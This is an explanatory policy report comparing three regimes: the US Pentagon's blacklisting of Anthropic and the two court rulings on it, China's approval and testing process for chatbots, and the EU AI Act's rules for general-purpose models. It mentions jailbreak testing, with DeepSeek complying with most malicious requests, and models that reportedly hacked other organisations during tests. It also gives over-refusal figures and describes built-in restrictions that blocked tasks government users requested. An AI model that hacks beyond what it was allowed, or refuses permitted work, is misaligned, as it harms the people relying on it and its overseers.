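American AI companies set rules for their customers, usually in a policy that lists forbidden uses of a model. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government systems, and ordered its staff to remove Claude. Two federal courts have since reviewed the designation and reached opposite results.

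### From a contract term to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

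In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. Anthropic knows its product better than its customers do, so as a supplier it has more standing to judge whether Claude is reliable than whether the law is good enough.

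On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the threat to use the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the threat to designate it a supply chain risk implied that it endangered national security.

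Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within a day, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the military was using Claude in its attack on Iran.

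Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page risk memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

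### Two statutes

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain purchases without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. It also covers subcontractors, so a firm that builds software for the military cannot get around the exclusion by putting Claude inside its own product. The supplier can still sell to the public. Hegseth's post also forbade defence contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work, but neither statute gave him that power, and the government's lawyers conceded in court that this ban had no basis in law.

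The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, one under Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the other under Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That act also allows officials to exclude a company from contracts across the whole government, but they had not issued such an order by spring 2026, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley.

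| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
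| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because of the rule on where to sue. On 26 March, Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors until she could decide the case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation. In an order quoted by MeriTalk, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon work.

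### Why the courts reached different results

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Lin held that Section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary preparing sabotage. In case No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. But Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering well-meaning suppliers too. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks can be manipulating the product's design so as to deny its function.

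Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires deliberate deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The change from "an adversary" in 2010 to "any person" in 2018 supports the majority's reading, since Congress evidently wanted a wider law. But every AI developer shapes what its models will and will not do. If the law requires no bad motive, the definition covers the whole industry, and the only real limit is whether the Secretary finds an exclusion necessary.

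The courts also looked at different technical risks. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A deployed model does not change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before they approve it. The government then shifted to the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Katsas considered that risk sufficient because the Pentagon needs new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install them, and that many other suppliers could also tamper with an update.

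Lin's point is strong against the fear of deliberate sabotage, for which the government had no evidence beyond its distrust of the company, but weaker against the fear that a new version of Claude might refuse an order. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Lin described one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

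Both courts also considered an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports in the D.C. Circuit record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the incident raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

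Lin and Katsas disagreed about free speech, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain because the same First Amendment applied in both cases. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and officials did so only after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had gone up. Katsas found instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

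There is evidence for both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports Katsas. But Katsas's contrast with AI regulation leaves out the speech that mattered most to Lin, the company's public criticism of the Pentagon over this contract. Lin also reviewed the posts of 27 February, which attacked "Leftwing nut jobs" and "corporate virtue-signaling", while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 designation.

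The judges also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon should have let Anthropic respond before acting, since nothing was too urgent to wait, and found no sign that officials had seriously considered milder measures. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly. It noted that Anthropic had contested the exclusion afterwards and that Hegseth had rejected its challenge on 3 June. It also accepted his preference for "a clean break" over the alternative of a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude.

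Lin found that the ban violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but she rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week after Lin's ruling (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*), though the administration was not united on it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive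 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases. The case was still open in mid-November, and the two sides do not appear to have settled.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's supporters appeal to democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses. Stratechery's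 *Anthropic and Alignment* asks what standard, if not the law, should decide which uses are allowed.

The bans also raised a practical worry, because no commander would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin instead read this remark as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations.

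The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two sides were mostly arguing about who would interpret the limits. That still matters a great deal for surveillance, because the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon, and Stratechery recalls that the Snowden revelations showed how creatively the agency can interpret the law.

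Anthropic's supporters can accept nearly all of the democratic argument. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin's ruling left the government free to stop buying Claude. The company's case concerns what may happen to a supplier that declines the Pentagon's terms. Henderson's warning on this point is hard to answer. She wrote that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer would not say whether it could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

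The government can answer, in part, that simply not renewing a contract would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael never raised the problem in his memorandum. The argument for government control would be stronger if every leading developer refused the same use, but in 2026 the military had alternatives.

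### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed to have won the guarantees that Anthropic could not. OpenAI would limit unmanned killing and mass surveillance through its own constraints on use, without writing the protections into the contract. In a leaked memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". OpenAI lost a prominent executive and received a protest letter from employees, and uninstalls of its app rose by almost 300 per cent.

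A contractual ban like Anthropic's gives the supplier a legal right, but Anthropic could not see whether the military was complying. Technical safeguards like OpenAI's can work without anyone reporting a violation, but if they are not in the contract, the customer has not promised to respect them. They are also legally vulnerable because, under Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, a model that its maker has built to refuse a military task fits the definition of a supply chain risk at least as well as a contract that forbids the task. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

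Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also filed in its support. In Lin's court, associations of government contractors said their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process.

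### How far the company was in control

Anthropic kept its two bans, and the Pentagon never obtained Claude on the terms it wanted. Parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, even though the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had labelled the company a risk. These events fit the platform-led description.

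But the refusal was expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Lin's rulings limited the damage, but the Section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work.

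The government's purchasing power probably did more than the designation to set the terms for military AI. Hegseth's January order put the same clause into every contract the Pentagon signs with the industry, which few customers could do. A company that wants Pentagon work has to accept the clause or hope for an exception. The Pentagon therefore largely makes its own rules, while developers still make them for ordinary users. The designation added a threat that no private customer could make, since a designated company can also lose the business of other contractors.

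Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Using it would have brought American practice closer to China's state-directed model by forcing Anthropic to supply a product on terms it had refused. Whether the act allows this for an AI model remains undecided.

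## China: how a generative AI service gets state approval

A company in China must get approval from officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) or its provincial offices before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The CAC regulates the internet and oversees online censorship. The company must show the officials where its training data came from and how the chatbot answers test questions, many of which are political. The American reviews of frontier models, by contrast, are at least nominally voluntary.

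### Three sets of rules

The CAC started with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, search results or products a user sees. It adopted rules in November 2021 that took effect in March 2022. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) published an English version in *Translation*. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they must not use customers' habits to charge them unfair prices.

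The rules also created a filing system for services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people. The company reports the type and purpose of its algorithm, along with its own assessment of it. On paper this is a light duty, since the company files within ten working days after it starts the service, and officials must issue a filing number within 30 working days if the documents are complete.

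In November 2022 the CAC and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media such as face-swapped videos and cloned voices. Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example through a phone or ID card number, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days later, and in April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. The CAC and six other regulators issued the final version that July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). These Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has an English text. Services must "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, and must not produce content that incites separatism or harms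 the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and copyright. Article 9 makes the company responsible for its chatbot's answers as if it had produced them itself. Companies therefore have a strong reason to be cautious, since a chatbot writes far more than anyone could check.

### Which services need approval

A start-up in China needs no approval under the Interim Measures to train a language model, however powerful, because Article 2 exempts research and development. It can also let its own staff use the model without approval. Whether the measures apply depends on public access to the model, whereas California's SB 53 uses computing power and revenue.

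Article 17 requires any service with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. The measures do not define these phrases, but a chatbot that will discuss any subject with anyone almost certainly qualifies. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result "dual filing", in which the start-up files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office.

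A company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model has less to do. It registers the app with the local office and must show users the model's name and filing number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

Foreign companies cannot avoid the rules by running a service from abroad, because Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block it. Apple has gone through the process, completing a filing in November that extends Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

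### The security standard

The Interim Measures do not explain how to assess a chatbot, so a national standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document on this, TC260-003, in February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is not binding by itself, but officials use it when they handle filings. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of the standard, shows that the main numbers are the same as in TC260-003.

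Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, and update it at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
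| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

The company also writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question.

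Before collecting training data, the start-up samples each source, such as a website, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers nearly all of the 31 risks. It samples again after collection, and then filters everything that remains. TC260-003 also banned the use of any information that the Chinese authorities block, but the 2025 standard's rules on data sources omit this ban.

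| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Chatbot's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Chatbot's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
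| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Some requirements are much harder to meet. Under the 2025 standard, assessors take 4,000 random items from the training data, and if any contain personal information, the company must have the person's consent or another legal basis for using it. Few companies that train on text from the open web could show that they have this for every person named. CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

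### One model that passes and one that fails

Suppose the Hangzhou start-up's data is in order and it now tests the chatbot. Its staff accept 930 of 1,000 answers (93 per cent), and its software accepts 915 of another 1,000 (91.5 per cent). The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96 per cent) and only 12 of the 300 it should answer (4 per cent), so it passes every test.

A more cautious competitor trains its chatbot to avoid anything close to politics. People and software each find 980 of 1,000 answers acceptable, and the chatbot refuses 297 of the 300 forbidden questions. But it fails because it also refuses 45 of the 300 permitted questions, including when the Qing dynasty ended and which ethnic groups live in Yunnan. That is 15 per cent, three times the limit.

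A failed test does not automatically end the application. Under TC260-003, the company marks the failed requirement as "does not conform" in its report, gives the reason and explains what it plans to do about it. The company can assess itself or hire an outside agency to do the assessment. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report.

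The pass rates are also less strict than they look. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism and the chatbot answers all 50 unacceptably, it loses only 2.5 percentage points and can still pass. Officials would be very unlikely to approve such a chatbot. Since the company writes its own questions, the official tests probably matter more than the company's.

### Testing by officials

The start-up submits its report to the provincial office, which reviews it and tests the chatbot. The central CAC then does its own check. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took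 months.

The filing process is much closer to licensing than its name suggests. In February 2026 Beijing's internet office announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still longer than the 30 working days that the algorithm rules allow for checking whether the papers are complete. Officials can give individual companies instructions, so the system mixes rule-making with direction.

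The number of approved services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 at the end of 2024. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of that year. By 31 October 2026, it had reached 1,245, and local offices had also registered 955 apps and features that use approved models. Approval is common, but we can't tell from these figures how hard it is to get, because the CAC's November notice does not give the number of failed applications.

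### After launch

Once the chatbot is public, the company must monitor what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content, and correct the model when it produces such content. Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires the company to report illegal content, and users who break the law, to the authorities.

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. They must put a visible or audible label on material that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has penalised apps, including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules.

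In July 2026 the CAC reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The product count is more than six times the combined total of approved services and registered apps three months later. Either many of the products had never gone through the process, or officials counted small tools that did not need to.

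Rules for services that imitate human personalities, such as AI companions, took effect the same month. In October 2025, China's national legislature passed an amended Cybersecurity Law with new provisions on AI, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025). The amended law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its AI provisions commit the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical rules and risk monitoring, but they do not create a new approval procedure.

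China has no general AI law. Officials promised on 3 November 2026 to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Until it passes, the approval of chatbots depends mainly on "interim" measures, which ministries issued and can change without a vote in the legislature.

### Political speech and safety

The standard combines censorship with protections that people in many countries would want. Its first group of eight risks lists criticism that officials consider subversive alongside terrorism and pornography. The minimum numbers of questions, which give some idea of the priorities, add up to 1,130. The first group accounts for 400 of these, or 35 per cent, while the fourteen risks in the last three groups, including privacy, copyright and wrong medical information, account for 280. A CSET overview of the Chinese standards links them to the leadership's concern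 that AI tools could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English, which suggests that developers deliberately restricted the models, in addition to any effect of censored training text.

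Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI models, found a higher refusal rate in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85 per cent of the company's 1,360 prompts. But Promptfoo had chosen subjects it expected the model to censor, so the figure does not show how often R1 refuses political questions in general. Refusal rates also miss censorship in which a chatbot answers with the official version of an event. Such an answer can count as acceptable under the standard.

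The evidence on other kinds of safety is less favourable to DeepSeek. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing office, tested models with a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI is part of a rival government, and it ran the downloadable model without the filters that a company adds to a public service in China. Still, the result shows that a model's own training may do little to prevent deliberate misuse. The standard includes an instruction for companies to watch for attacks, but no pass rate for resisting them.

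The approval process also does little about the catastrophic risks that American state laws focus on. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks it lists is specific to these dangers, so a company can meet every pass rate without running a test designed for them. The measures do not apply to a model that its developer never offers to the public.

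The Chinese state has less control over a model's political answers once a company publishes the model's weights, because users abroad can retrain it. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 and in February 2025 released a version that answers questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

### Plans, money and shareholdings

The approval process mostly restricts what AI products can do, while the state uses plans and money to influence what companies build. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then chose companies to lead particular fields: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. General-purpose chatbots were not among these fields, and DeepSeek did not yet exist.

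The State Council's "AI+" initiative, launched in August 2025, focuses on spreading AI through the economy. It calls for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Its six areas include science, industry, public services and international cooperation, which China also pursues through the new World AI Cooperation Organization. The five-year plan that the legislature approved in March 2026 continues the initiative. Planning officials said in November that they would expand the use of AI across industries to find new sources of economic growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

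Public money supports these goals. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Cities offer smaller subsidies. Shanghai's 2026 programme gives companies vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. The supplier must be unaffiliated with the applicant, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The city names favoured industries, such as self-driving cars, health care and finance, but companies choose their suppliers and decide what to build.

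A shareholding can give the state influence over a company. In 2021 an investor partly owned by a fund with links to the CAC bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The purchase was too small to provide serious funding, so its value to the state was probably the board seat. The CAC also approves the company's AI services, which makes it harder for managers to ignore the director.

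### How much companies can bargain

Du (2025) counted themes in policy documents for the dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*. Du calls China's model state-centric and finds that Chinese texts emphasize binding legislation more than American or European texts do. But official texts are poor evidence of whether companies obey the rules or who influenced them.

The state loosened the Interim Measures before adopting them. The April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment before any generative AI product reached the public. Companies would also have had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final measures limit the assessment to services that can influence public opinion, call for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and drop the three-month deadline. They also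 explicitly exclude research and internal use, a change that Han Kun Law Offices (2023) emphasise.

Companies wanted looser rules, but their influence is hard to separate from disagreement within the government. The CAC wrote the draft alone, while the planning agency and the science ministry, which are responsible for economic growth and technology, helped write the final version. The final version kept the ban on subversive content.

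Companies also help write the technical rules. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both versions of the security standard, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. They worked with state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This lets companies warn officials about impractical requirements, and gives the largest ones a say in tests their smaller competitors must also pass.

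In a more recent concession, the National Data Administration published draft rules on 26 November 2026 that would let a court or regulator reduce or waive an AI company's liability if the company had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions. Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (2026) reports that companies would still have to prevent output that conflicts with "mainstream" values.

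Companies also have bargaining power because local governments compete to attract them. The Beijing Municipal Government advertises that the city accounts for 30 per cent of the country's approved models (*Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*, 2026). Officials who celebrate the number of approvals have a reason to help companies through the review, although the central CAC can still reject the applications. In July 2026 alone, Hangzhou, Xiamen and Wuhan published draft rules or measures to promote their AI industries. A start-up that dislikes one city's terms can look for better ones elsewhere in China, though it would face the same political limits.

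DeepSeek is the best evidence that the state does not plan everything. The hedge fund High-Flyer created the company in 2023 and paid for its early work. DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. Private companies had already made this approach successful when officials promised support for open-source AI seven months later, in the AI+ initiative. They also encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source AI.

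In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, in line with the national goal of relying less on American technology. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

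## European Union: the AI Act's first enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can offer a general-purpose chatbot in the European Union without official permission, which China requires, but it must meet the duties in the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate whether it does. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first companies it questioned. By early December, the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both because their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing at all.

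### The structure of the Act

The AI Act regulates most AI according to its use, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. It bans a few practices. Employers, for example, may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and helping officials examine asylum claims. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

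Transparency rules apply more widely. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. The Act places almost no duties on companies that make or use ordinary spam filters.

General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because their developers cannot foresee every use. Negotiators gave these models their own chapter in 2023, after ChatGPT's success. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Only the Commission enforces this chapter, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

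### Duties on general-purpose models

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give the documents to the AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They need a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting website owners' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk".

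Systemic risk means, roughly, that a very capable model could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computational operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold, but with half the data it would need 6 × 10²⁴ and stay below it. California and New York set their thresholds at ten times the EU's.

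The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The threshold therefore matters less than in the American laws, although someone still has to notice that a smaller model is dangerous.

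Article 55 sets extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, and protect them against theft. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" has become important in the dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic.

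### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright explain how to comply with Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers Article 55.

Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and loss of human control over the model. They send the AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. They also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

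OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, as did Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were also missing from the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

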